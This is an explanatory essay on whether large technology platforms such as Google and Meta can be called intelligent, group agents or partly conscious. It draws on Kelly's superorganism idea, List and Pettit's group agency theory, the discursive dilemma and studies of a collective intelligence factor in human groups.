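# Can large technology platforms be described as intelligent or partly conscious systems?

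## What the claim says and where it came from

Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and a handful of similar firms run services on which billions of people search, read, shop and talk to one another. Software selects most of what each person sees there and adjusts its selections using data on what people do next. Since at least the late 2000s, some writers have described these firms, or the networks around them, as agents with goals of their own, as intelligent, and occasionally as conscious. Herbert Spencer had already compared society to an organism in the nineteenth century, and H. G. Wells later proposed a "world brain", a unified system of knowledge open to everyone. Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* lists both among the forerunners of the "global brain", the idea that people and their computers together form a thinking network. Philosophers still study the comparison between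 organisations and machines. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop included a keynote on organisational structure as a kind of AI technology.

Part of the claim is uncontroversial, since a company can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classes this legal agency as conventional, while the moral agency of companies remains contested. The dispute is about whether a company has goals that it acts on, how capable it is, what it knows about itself, and whether it feels anything. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, hold that intelligence and consciousness could in principle occur entirely separately, though they also argue that general intelligence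 needs many of the features that theories link to consciousness.

### What "Google" refers to

"Google" can mean the company, with its staff, rules and software working together. It can also mean only the ranking system, the software that selects and orders what each user sees, or the company together with its users. It matters which one is meant, and writers switch between them.

Whether a platform has learned something can depend on what counts as part of it, even when everyone agrees on the facts. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, an essay from around October 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that Google had "learned to spell" by watching people who spell well, and now corrects people who don't. If "Google" means the software, it acquired an ability from data, which is learning in a fairly ordinary sense. If it means the company, there was also something like an aim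 and a decision, because engineers saw a problem and managers paid for a fix. But if the users count as part of the system, there was much less learning, because the good spellers already knew how to spell and the only change is that their knowledge now reaches the bad spellers.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", meaning the set of choices an observer makes before measuring it. The paper starts from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that checking any of the four first requires a choice. For example, someone studying a person holding a stick may or may not count the stick as part of the person. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description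 "wants the room at 20 degrees", so the observer needs a further principle to rule out such empty goals.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. That would be a serious problem if every frame were equally good. Abel and colleagues leave the choice of frame open, but they mention one candidate rule, preferring the frame that predicts or explains best, under which some descriptions are worse than others. For platforms, the practical lesson is more modest: an argument should state where the system's boundary is and keep it fixed throughout. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes the same complaint about debates over machine consciousness, in which people ask whether "the AI" suffers before anyone has checked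 that the phrase refers to one unified thing.

### Agency, intelligence, self-knowledge, experience

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. In List's example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there. A group agent is an organised group that forms beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them with reasonable consistency. List considers firms, courts and states plausible cases, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street.

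Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across varied and changing situations. A commuter who finds the bridge closed and works out another route shows some intelligence, and coping with a rail strike the week after shows more. The word is vague at its boundaries. Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *AI and Consciousness* that even a flywheel qualifies on a liberal enough definition, since it stores and releases energy as needed to keep a machine turning smoothly. The requirement of varied situations excludes the flywheel, which only smooths the machine's motion.

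"Quasi-intelligent" ought to mean that a thing has some abilities of an intelligent agent and lacks others. A search engine in 2008, for example, could correct most users' spelling but could not plan a weekend trip. The label is close to useless without a list of those abilities. Francis Heylighen, a Brussels cyberneticist and a leading advocate of the global brain, explained why in a 2011 interview available on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A hedgehog may solve problems that a magpie can't, while the magpie solves others that the hedgehog can't. Neither is then more intelligent than the other, and no single score can rank them. Heylighen thought the same was true of people and global networks, and it seems at least as true of people and companies.

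Self-monitoring is the collection of information about one's own states and effects, as a car does with a fuel gauge. Self-awareness also requires a system to represent its states as its own and use that representation in reports and decisions, but neither term includes feeling. For example, a driver shows self-awareness by saying "I'm too tired for this" and handing over the keys.

Feeling belongs to phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers usually define the term by example. Schwitzgebel suggests pinching the back of your hand and noticing the sting. Five minutes ago you also knew that pomegranates are red, but you weren't thinking about it, and that knowledge, though mental, didn't feel like anything. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access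 consciousness, in which information is available throughout a system for reasoning, report and action, and from self-consciousness. Even if a system modelled itself as an object distinct from the rest of the world, and knew that it was doing so, one could still ask whether any of this felt like something.

### Three readings of "semi-conscious"

Someone who calls Google semi-conscious may mean only that some of its parts, the staff, are conscious. That is true of any group of people, so it can't be what makes platforms interesting.

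The phrase can also mean that the company as a whole has some of the functions that scientists associate with consciousness. When a service fails and an alert reaches every team, and they all drop their work to respond, the company has something that resembles access consciousness. This reading can be tested by tracing where information goes inside a firm. But it concerns how the firm is organised, so a person could accept it and still deny that the firm feels anything.

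The remaining reading is that the company as a whole has faint experience, so that there is something it is like to be Meta, though not very much. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) distinguishes faint experience, which is still definitely experience, from borderline cases. In a borderline case, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that experience is present, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not. Schwitzgebel defends borderline cases by arguing that most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through a brain, and that a sharp line across such a scale would be surprising. Many philosophers, including John Searle and David Chalmers, reject such cases, often because they find half an experience inconceivable.

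Schwitzgebel also doubts that complicated creatures have only faint experience. A lizard has elaborate vision, so if it is conscious, it presumably has more than a single speck of experience. If that reasoning carries over to organisations (it may not), "faintly conscious" is an odd description of a company that processes as much information as Google does. Rich experience, a borderline case, or no experience would be less surprising. A chapter of Schwitzgebel's *The Weirdness of the World* makes a bolder claim about a large group, arguing that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

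### Kelly's superorganism

Kelly wrote about something larger than any company, the "One Machine", which is the sum of all computing devices connected online. He proposed treating it as a superorganism, as biologists treat a beehive. A hive can regulate its working temperature by fanning thousands of wings, although a single bee cannot regulate its own. Kelly wanted a claim that someone could prove false, so he split the idea into four grades and made a prediction for each.

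| Grade | Evidence Kelly offered | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured superorganism | A clear boundary (a device is inside while it communicates with the rest); growth of nearly 66% a year; efficient servers using 11 watts per kilogram, against 1 to 10 for living cells | Further growth, with energy use per kilogram close to an organism's |
| Autonomous | Hijacked networks of up to a million computers that flood a target with traffic; feedback loops and scale-free patterns in internet traffic | More of these patterns and loops within a decade, and more autonomous traffic management |
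| Smart | Google's spelling and translation; Amazon's anticipation of what people will buy; a constant search for energy, money and talent | More languages, more questions answered, more money handled, harder to turn off |
| Conscious | Nothing firm; a 2002 study of some 300 million data packets could not explain about 5% of the malformed ones | An active map of itself that helps to control it |

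Kelly suspected that the Machine had passed the first two grades and was entering the third. He did not claim it was conscious.

The evidence for autonomy is thin. A person controls a hijacked network, and scale-free patterns also appear in earthquakes, which nobody considers self-governing. Kelly himself warned against making too much of the traffic studies. The case for smartness is more interesting, but it relies on a wider definition of the system. Kelly grouped Google, Amazon, Yahoo and Microsoft's online services under the name "el Goog" and compared their behaviour to a clever animal's, in that el Goog looks for cheap power, draws in investors' money and hires the brightest people it can find. The first grade, however, included only devices. Recruiters and executives do the hiring, so much of the goal-seeking comes from people the original definition left out, even if Kelly later calls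 the resulting intelligence "half humanity, half computer chip". The predictions for this grade have held up well, but most of them also follow from expecting a profitable industry to keep growing.

The self-map is the most promising proposal in the essay because it could be tested. Researchers could disturb the map and see whether the rest of the system is disturbed. Kelly added that the map would not require self-awareness. A positive result would show that the system monitors itself and that this monitoring affects its behaviour, which is well short of showing that it has experiences.

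### "Google Consciousness"

Maf Lewis and Rome Viharo (2011) took up the grade that Kelly had left open in *Google consciousness*, a talk at TEDxCardiff. They were social-media strategists whose work included getting clients' pages to the top of Google's results. They opened with a story about Amazonian healers who say they get their knowledge from conscious plants, then played a recording of the philosopher Daniel Dennett explaining his "fame in the brain" theory. In this theory, many contents compete for control of the brain's activities, and a person is conscious of whichever wins, without anything further having to happen. Lewis then repeated the speech with websites in place of brain contents. He said that sites compete for first place, something always wins, and the winner is what the searcher discovers, and he asked, "Therefore, is Google conscious?"

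Viharo admitted that this started as a taunt. He wanted to discredit Dennett's theory by drawing a silly conclusion from it, and was surprised when people who liked the theory accepted the conclusion. His argument is that if winning a competition is all there is to consciousness, then Google is conscious. A listener can either accept that Google is conscious or reject that account of consciousness.

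The parallel is also looser than the wordplay suggests. In Dennett's version, the winner dominates what the brain does next. A page that wins a search appears at the top of one person's screen, but it doesn't dominate the rest of Google, where countless other pages are winning other searches at the same moment. The parallel may be closer if the system includes users, with their clicks and links. Lewis and Viharo did include them, and described Google as "simply the result of our collective user experience". But then the candidate for consciousness is a network of people and software, of which the company is only one part.

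For scientific backing they turned to Heylighen, who told them that consciousness centres on selection and encouraged them to consider Google as a candidate. They also reported with some pride that Heylighen had since cited Google's ranking of important sites in an interview. In that interview, on the IEET site, Heylighen credits the example to Viharo, so some of the outside support came from the speakers themselves. Heylighen also raised a difficulty for their view there. He modelled conscious reflection on the global workspace, a theory in which the brain broadcasts one difficult problem at a time to all its specialised parts. He saw no particular reason for a global brain to develop such a bottleneck, since billions of people and computers can work on many problems at once. The interviewer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, thought harder problems might produce one.

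Heylighen was more willing to attribute feeling to platforms. He described subjective experience as the anticipation that a brain builds from past associations, and saw no essential difference between this and how Amazon predicts what a customer may like next. When Goertzel asked about the "hard problem", the question of why any such process should feel like something, Heylighen called it badly formulated. For a reader who thinks the problem is real, his comparison shows only that recommendation software shares a function with brains. Heylighen calls the global brain a metaphor in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his 2011 history of the idea.

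### What the description could be good for

Viharo concluded, "Google may be conscious. Maybe. But, so what?" and then moved on to online democracy. There are some decent answers to that question.

Dennett's test for agency, which List adopts for companies, is to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and see whether its behaviour becomes predictable. This works for people, but physics works better for volcanoes. If corporations are intelligent agents, as Danny Hillis and Benjamin Kuipers have argued, then assuming that Meta wants more of people's time should let us predict something that we couldn't predict just from knowing that its managers earn more when people stay longer. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats such success as evidence of agency rather than agency itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability to drive.

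The description might also help to assign responsibility. When harm results from committee rules and software settings that no single employee chose, the company itself can still be held to account if it is an agent. But the people who did make choices could then escape blame. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personhood for AI could let human actors hide behind "synthetic fronts", and executives could hide in the same way behind a company that the public has come to see as a mind.

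Moral standing depends far more on experience than on intelligence. If Google could suffer, a court that broke it up might wrong the company itself as well as its staff and shareholders. Chandaria and colleagues write that wrongly attributing consciousness to AI diverts resources and protections from people and animals, while failing to recognize it where it exists could leave suffering on a vast scale without legal protection. They add that consciousness does not guarantee moral standing, since a being whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant might have no welfare to protect. A regulator deciding whether to break up a platform company can therefore use the agent description to predict the company's response without having a reason to consider its feelings.

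## Philosophical arguments that a company is an agent

List developed his definition of an agent with the philosopher Philip Pettit, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define an agent as something that has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) points out that they treat these three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. On their view, anything that meets all three is therefore an agent, whether or not it has a brain, a body or feelings.

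Suppose a platform company's weekly figures show teenagers leaving for a rival that offers short videos. The company's annual plan sets a target for the time teenagers spend on its service, and within months it launches short videos of its own. The figures represent the world and the target supplies a motive. Whether the company is an agent then depends on how reliably the figures and the target affect what it does. Many organisations fall short because nobody reads their figures or funds their targets. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) describes List and Pettit's standards of reliability: an agent's beliefs should fit the facts as far as possible, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and it should act on them.

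People can also act together without forming a group agent. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, gives the examples of workers on strike and friends carrying a sofa, where each participant still decides individually. Similarly, a million users who post the same hashtag one afternoon may have a large effect, but the group has no belief or goal of its own.

### French's decision structures

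Beginning in 1979, Peter French argued that corporations are moral persons because they have what he called a corporate internal decision structure. The structure consists of a chart showing who answers to whom and a set of rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's.

If an engineer changes a platform's ranking system to favour posts that attract comments, the change is the company's act when the right people approve it in a launch review under company policy, and the engineer's act when it is made without approval. The company may also have acted for a reason that none of these people had. The engineer may have wanted a promotion and the reviewer may have wanted to finish work, while the reason recorded in the approved document is that people who receive comments come back more often. French allowed that such a structure can combine the behaviour of machines, as well as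 people, into a corporate act, so the account extends easily to a firm that runs on software.

Critics replied that organisation charts are a poor guide to how companies make decisions. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006) reviews objections from Larry May, Thomas Donaldson and others, and considers informal decisions alongside formal ones. Another problem is that French's rules establish only when an act belongs to the company. A company could authorise every act properly and still regularly contradict itself. List and Pettit's requirement of consistency is meant to exclude such companies.

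### Looking inside the company or watching from outside

Does Google believe that chatbots threaten its search business? There are two main accounts of what would make the answer yes.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever internal state plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Certain inputs must cause the state, and the state must cause certain further states and behaviour. If falling search traffic leads a company to produce a forecast, and the forecast leads it to move money and engineers into chatbots, then the forecast may be playing the role that a belief plays in a person.

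An interpretivist judges whether a company is an agent by observing it from outside. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argued that some groups are literally agents with beliefs and intentions, and later defended the idea in the book *Groups as Agents* by building on Dennett's test. According to Ritchie's 2016 review of the same title, the observer attributes to the company the beliefs and goals that a rational agent in its position ought to have, and the attribution is justified if it succeeds in explaining and predicting what the company does. Tollefsen considers this closer to ordinary practice than functionalism, since people routinely attribute beliefs to one another without knowing anything about each other's internal workings.

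Ritchie notes that the book relies on interpretivism without arguing for it, and asks who the interpreter is. Two analysts may read Ford's pricing differently, but we want a single answer about what Ford believes. An interpretivist could appeal to an ideal observer who knows everything the company does and makes no mistakes, though that moves the theory some way from ordinary practice.

Outward behaviour can also mislead. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars operates by radio so well that it behaves like anyone else. Someone predicting its behaviour from the outside would wrongly take the body for an agent. Similarly, a real subsidiary may look like an independent firm with its own plans while its parent company dictates every move. Platform companies pose a further difficulty because they control their public statements carefully, which makes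 those statements dubious evidence of what they intend. Graff (2025) raises this difficulty in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* when discussing whether social media companies intend to manipulate their users. Graff's example is a line from Google's advice to app makers about maximising revenue, which other philosophers had cited as evidence of a manipulative intention. The line shows an interest in revenue, but not what kinds of influence are supposed to produce it.

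List takes a position between the two camps, treating successful prediction only as evidence of agency. This seems the better approach to judging companies, because an investigator can start with a company's behaviour and then reverse the conclusion after reading the board minutes.

### A safety panel that contradicts itself

List and Pettit argue that a company's beliefs are not simply the beliefs of most of the people who run it. Their main argument is the discursive dilemma, in which people whose beliefs are individually consistent reach contradictory conclusions by majority vote.

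Imagine a platform company asks a panel of three to review a feature. The company will withdraw the feature if and only if it harms teenagers and the harm cannot be reduced.

| | The feature harms teenagers | The harm cannot be reduced | Both are true, so withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three panel members are consistent. C sees no harm to teenagers, but thinks that if there were any, no redesign would help. Yet the majority answers contradict one another. If the panel adopts them all, the company will both affirm and deny that the feature does harm that nobody can reduce.

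To be consistent, the company must disagree with most of its panel on at least one of the three questions. If it accepts both premises, it must accept the conclusion, which B and C reject. If it rejects the conclusion, it must also reject at least one of the premises, each of which two of the three members accept.

Other groups can face the same problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to questions linked in this way if it accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions.

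The company might give the premises priority. The panel then votes on harm and on whether anyone can reduce it, draws the conclusion from those votes, and the company removes the feature. Or the company might give the conclusion priority and keep the feature. The panel must then reject one of its premises, but, as Moen points out, this procedure doesn't determine which, so the company would have no settled reason for its decision. Pettit has favoured a less mechanical solution, in which members notice that their answers conflict, discuss them, and change some of their votes to make the group's answers consistent.

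When a decision depends on three premises, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In List's example, a company's board will install a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is affordable. A majority accepts each premise, but every member rejects one of them and so opposes installation. If the board goes by its votes on the premises, the firm concludes that it should install the device.

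The argument proves that a group's view on a question can differ from the majority's view, and even from every member's view, but not that the group has a mind. A spreadsheet that counts the votes and applies the rule would reach the same result, and someone who knew all the votes and the rule could predict it exactly. List accepts that what a group does depends entirely on what its members do, but claims that this dependence can be too complicated for a simple summary of members' opinions on the question at hand to capture.

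Real platform companies seldom decide things by a vote among equals, but something similar can happen without voting. One team estimates harm, another estimates the cost of a fix, and a policy that a third team wrote years ago determines what follows from those estimates. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, describes employees who create a company's commitments just by doing their jobs, without ever being in a position to see them. This seems to be a more realistic way for a company to form a belief that no employee shares.

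Moen uses the dilemma against List and Pettit by asking how members will vote once they know the procedure. Suppose the panel gives the premises priority and B badly wants to keep the feature. B believes it harms teenagers but votes that it doesn't. Only A now supports the claim of harm, so the company concludes there is none and keeps the feature. If A and B are right about the harm, the company now has a false belief that two of its three panellists don't share. An observer who knew what B wanted would have predicted this result, but treating the company as an agent trying to get the facts right would have led to the wrong prediction.

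People also deceive themselves, and we still call them agents. Moen replies that only groups are made up of several agents. B has separate interests and can work against the panel in a way that part of a person's brain cannot work against the person. List concedes that for some purposes we have to look at the individuals, but argues that for others we still need to refer to the group. That seems right, but Moen's point could still matter a great deal for a platform company if the staff who judge whether a product is harmful also gain from its growth.

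### Shorthand, and whether the group does any work

H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals bear moral responsibility. On this view, blaming a company is shorthand for a longer statement about people. Kirk Ludwig has worked out in detail what that longer statement might be. When a spokesperson announces that Google will appeal against a fine, the announcement counts as Google's because people have given the spokesperson that role and accept what follows from it. "Google will appeal" can be true, but its truth requires only individuals with intentions and roles.

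List answers that nobody has a scheme for translating talk about firms into talk about their members. Economists explain a firm's prices by treating it as an agent that maximises expected profit, and many different combinations of managers and opinions could produce the same price. List therefore argues for realism on the grounds that if a science can't explain something without assuming that a group is an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields they can't see directly. He also notes that people still blame Exxon for publicly disparaging climate science that its own researchers had got right decades earlier, even though the managers and staff have changed.

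Staff turnover is less of a problem for Ludwig than it appears, because "Whoever had the authority to approve the launch approved it" is a statement about individuals and stays true however many of them resign. Economists also explain firms through managers whose interests differ from those of shareholders, so treating a firm as a profit-maximising agent may be only a useful simplification. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is just a fiction.

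The safety device case is harder for individualists because no individual believes the result. They can reply that the board members *accept* it, meaning that they agree to act on it in their official roles. Some philosophers conclude that groups accept things but never believe them. A realist about group agents might answer that a belief is just a standing acceptance that guides action and responds to evidence. The two sides then agree about what happens in the boardroom but disagree about how much the word "belief" requires.

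Robert Rupert questions whether group states cause anything, even if we can describe them. Employees read a memo, form beliefs about what their bosses want, and change the software. Once we have described the memo and the employees, the company's own "belief" seems to add nothing to the explanation.

List responds with a test for causes. A company's intention causes its action if two things hold: without the intention, other things being equal, the action would not have happened; and with the intention, it would still have happened had circumstances been slightly different. Suppose that a panel of three hundred backs both premises by a wide margin, and the company resolves to withdraw the feature. Without the resolution, the feature stays. With it, the feature goes, even if twenty panellists had voted the other way. No single panellist's opinion passes the test, but the resolution does. (The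 panel of three is a poor illustration, because each premise there passes by a single vote. List allows that in such close cases the individual attitudes and the group's intention can both be causes.)

List makes a related point about control. Giving a person information or a motive is usually a better way to change what they do than interfering with particular neurons. Likewise, changing a platform company's targets might be a better way to change its behavior than persuading its engineers one by one. This is a good answer to the objection that group states do nothing. But the resolution in the example is also a document that people read, and Rupert could agree that the document matters while denying that it is a state of mind. Causal influence alone doesn't show that it is one, since a thermostat's setting also controls the temperature of a room.

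### When a founder has the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Perhaps the agent that people call "Meta" is Zuckerberg himself, acting through his employees.

The theory of group agency gives this objection some support. Moen explains that a group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are just the dictator's. The same is true of a group that always follows a fixed subset of its members. Pettit calls realism about such cases "redundant". We can speak of the group as an agent, but we would learn just as much if we named the person in charge.

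A founder who holds a majority of the votes still doesn't make all the company's decisions. The founder can choose the directors, and through them stop or start almost anything, but can't review the thousands of adjustments that staff and software make to a large service, and so relies on the company's own reports. If those reports leave out a problem, the founder won't know about it. In such cases, the company and the founder shape each other's opinions.

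List's test for causes can help here if we apply it to one decision at a time, asking whether the company would have done the same thing if the founder had wanted something else. Facebook's 2021 change of name to Meta, and the huge spending on virtual reality that went with it, probably don't show any independence. An ordinary week's changes to the ranking of posts might show a good deal of independence, if they follow from targets and test results that the founder never sees. A founder who could overrule those changes but doesn't know about them has power over the company but doesn't supply all of its beliefs.

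A change of leadership is also useful evidence. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, and Google went on selling search advertising much as before, which suggests that the goal did not exist only in their heads. This isn't conclusive, because they kept their votes and any successor would have had the same financial reasons to continue. The founder objection therefore applies only to some decisions. A company may be an agent in its own right in routine business but still follow one person on the largest questions.

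### Recommendation algorithms as parts of the agent

In the arguments so far, the group's members are people and software is their tool. *Toward an Enactivist Account of What Constitutes Collective Action* (2025) argues that machine-learning recommendation algorithms should count as constituents of certain group agents. The paper draws on enactivism, an approach that ties mind to the activity by which living things sustain themselves and explore their surroundings. A standard example is a bacterium, which keeps producing the membrane that separates it from its environment.

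A group agent consists of people, who are themselves agents, and enactivists hold that an individual agent also consists of smaller agents. Theories of group agency and enactivism therefore both have to explain how smaller agents make up a larger one. The paper gives an enactivist account of how this happens in collective action, and concludes that non-human processes, both natural and artificial, can help make up groups that we normally think of as human.

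One way to see the appeal of calling a company an agent is to treat it as a self-sustaining system. Suppose that a part of such a system helps keep the system going, and that the system keeps the part going in return. Employees fit this description because their work brings in the revenue that pays them. A ranking system fits it too. It holds people's attention, which brings in advertising money to pay for the machines and engineers that keep it running. The electricity grid also keeps the company going, but it would survive without the company, so it belongs to the surroundings.

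This criterion is awkward for platforms because it may also make users parts of the agent. Users supply the posts and data that sustain the service, and the service sustains some of their habits in turn. If users are parts of the agent, the agent is no longer the company. The group might also be something other than a company, such as a protest movement whose members found one another through recommendations. Showing that an algorithm is part of some group agent therefore would not show that the agent is Meta.

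Being part of an agent doesn't make an algorithm an agent itself. Enactivists have particular reason to reject that inference, since they hold that minds work in fundamentally different ways from mechanisms that run entirely on programs from outside, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, observes that the engineers who build autonomous systems use a concept of agency far removed from the one in the philosophy of action. For a company, the weaker claim that the algorithm is part of an agent may be more useful anyway. If a ranking system is part of the agent, then what it has learned about users is information the company can act on, even if no employee could put it into words.

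### Free will and blame

Philosophers disagree about whether companies, if they are agents, have free will. Some suspect that outside forces control what companies do, and that blaming companies therefore makes no sense. Hess replied in 2014 that a company can act freely because it acts from its own reasons. List goes further and argues that a company could also have acted otherwise.

List sets three conditions for free will: the thing must be an agent with intentions, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its intentions must cause what it does. The theory of group agency is meant to show that a company meets the first condition, and the test for causes is meant to show that it meets the third. To illustrate the second, List describes a firm deciding whether to invest in a new market. Until it decides, nothing at the level of the firm rules out either option, and a social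 scientist would say it faces a choice.

List argues that a company's future can be open even if everything in its managers' brains already determines the outcome, because the two claims concern different levels of description. "The board is undecided" covers a vast number of detailed arrangements of neurons and opinions. Each arrangement might lead to exactly one outcome, but the board's being undecided is compatible with either decision, so the future is open at the level of the company. A sceptic will say that this openness only reflects what the description leaves out. List replies that sciences from meteorology to economics work with possibilities at their own level, and that if we believe our best theories of agents, we should believe in the choices those theories describe.

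List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests that a company can have a choice even when it says competition left it none. Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by betraying everything he stood for. Similarly, a platform company that copies a rival's addictive feature to protect its growth could have chosen not to, but it cared more about growth.

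List acknowledges that this argument for corporate free will presupposes that companies are agents, so it adds no new evidence that they are. He expects that people who are reluctant to accept corporate free will are really uneasy about group agency. The argument also requires that free will be possible without experience, since List thinks that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness. Free will is not enough for blame. On List's account, chimpanzees may have a basic form of free will, but we don't hold them morally responsible because they lack our capacity to think about right and wrong. A company would need some equivalent of that capacity, such as a process through which objections about harm can change its decisions.

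Philosophy Talk's *Is Facebook Morally Responsible?* (2021) uses a different standard to argue that Facebook is partly to blame for vaccine misinformation. Under this standard, a person is responsible for an outcome if the mechanism that produced it was the person's own and responds to reasons. Facebook can change its algorithms when it has reason to, and often does. But the misinformation also spreads through the minds of users, which Facebook doesn't own, so the essay calls the company a joint owner of the process.

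Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, assumes that social media companies are corporate agents and argues that they therefore have a duty to protect people from dangerous posts and to avoid complicity in them. An individualist could try to restate that duty as a list of duties for directors and engineers, but this is difficult when the organisation as a whole could reasonably have foreseen a harm and no individual in it could have. Graff thinks this can happen at social media companies and proposes judging them by something like negligence. A company would meet that standard if it predictably put its users' autonomy at risk and could have refrained, so a regulator would not need to find an intention in the company, its staff or its software.

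## Laboratory and network measurements of group intelligence

A company could be an agent and still be bad at achieving its goals. Psychologists have measured how capable groups are using a method they first developed for individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Charles Spearman documented this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general factor, now called *g*, which is the main thing intelligence tests measure.

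In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They defined a group's collective intelligence as its general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

### A general factor for groups

In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

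The researchers then used factor analysis, a method of finding a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50%, so groups seemed to resemble people in this respect.

The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because it is mostly another way of reporting a modest average correlation between tasks. Even if five tasks are uncorrelated, the first factor will account for at least a fifth of the variance, because it can always match one of the tasks. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%. The 43% fell to 31% when the researchers used a method that counts only the variance the tasks have in common.

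The factor's ability to predict performance on another task is better evidence. Each group received a score, *c*, which combined its results on the tasks and gave more weight to those most closely tied to the factor. At the end of the session, the groups played checkers against a computer, and *c* correlated with their performance at 0.52. The researchers had also tested each member's intelligence separately. The group's average intelligence correlated with its checkers performance at only 0.18, and the intelligence of its most intelligent member at 0.13. With 40 groups, neither of these last two correlations is distinguishable from zero.

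A second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, gave similar results. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance, and *c* predicted how well groups did on an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted performance among 63 people who worked on the same problem alone (r = 0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict the group's performance (r = 0.18), even before controlling for *c*.

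Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26). It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. These results offer a rough experimental parallel to List and Pettit's argument about beliefs, since they suggest that a group's ability can differ from what its members' abilities would lead one to expect.

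### Critics and replications

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They thought even the small correlations might be too high, partly because a few groups that have stopped trying will do badly at everything, which can make unrelated tasks look related. The data were also nested, so observations from the same cluster were not independent.

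In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about the tasks and that the data did not support the claim that members' effort and ability had inflated the correlations. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

The largest body of evidence for a general factor of collective intelligence comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. How well a group collaborated best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by its members' skill and then its composition.

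Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, note that the factor accounted for an average of 44% of the variance in these studies and that the average correlation between tasks was 0.27, almost exactly as in the 2010 experiments. But they point out that Riedl and colleagues included only their own studies, all of which used a set of online tests from MIT. Most published studies that used other tests reached different conclusions.

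*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review with wider coverage, includes 19 samples, seven of them from researchers with no connection to Woolley. Woolley and co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. This pattern is uncomfortable, but it may have an innocent explanation. The independent teams generally used fewer tasks, in some cases only three, and a general factor is hard to establish from so few.

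The failures also differ from one another. Bates and Gupta found a factor, but individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, which is close to the opposite of the 2010 result. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports that no factor emerged when people used a commercial text-based tool. The experimenters concluded that the original factor reflected an ability to work well face to face. But in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), Engel, Woolley and colleagues had found a factor in groups that could communicate only by typing, so typing alone can't explain its absence in the other experiment.

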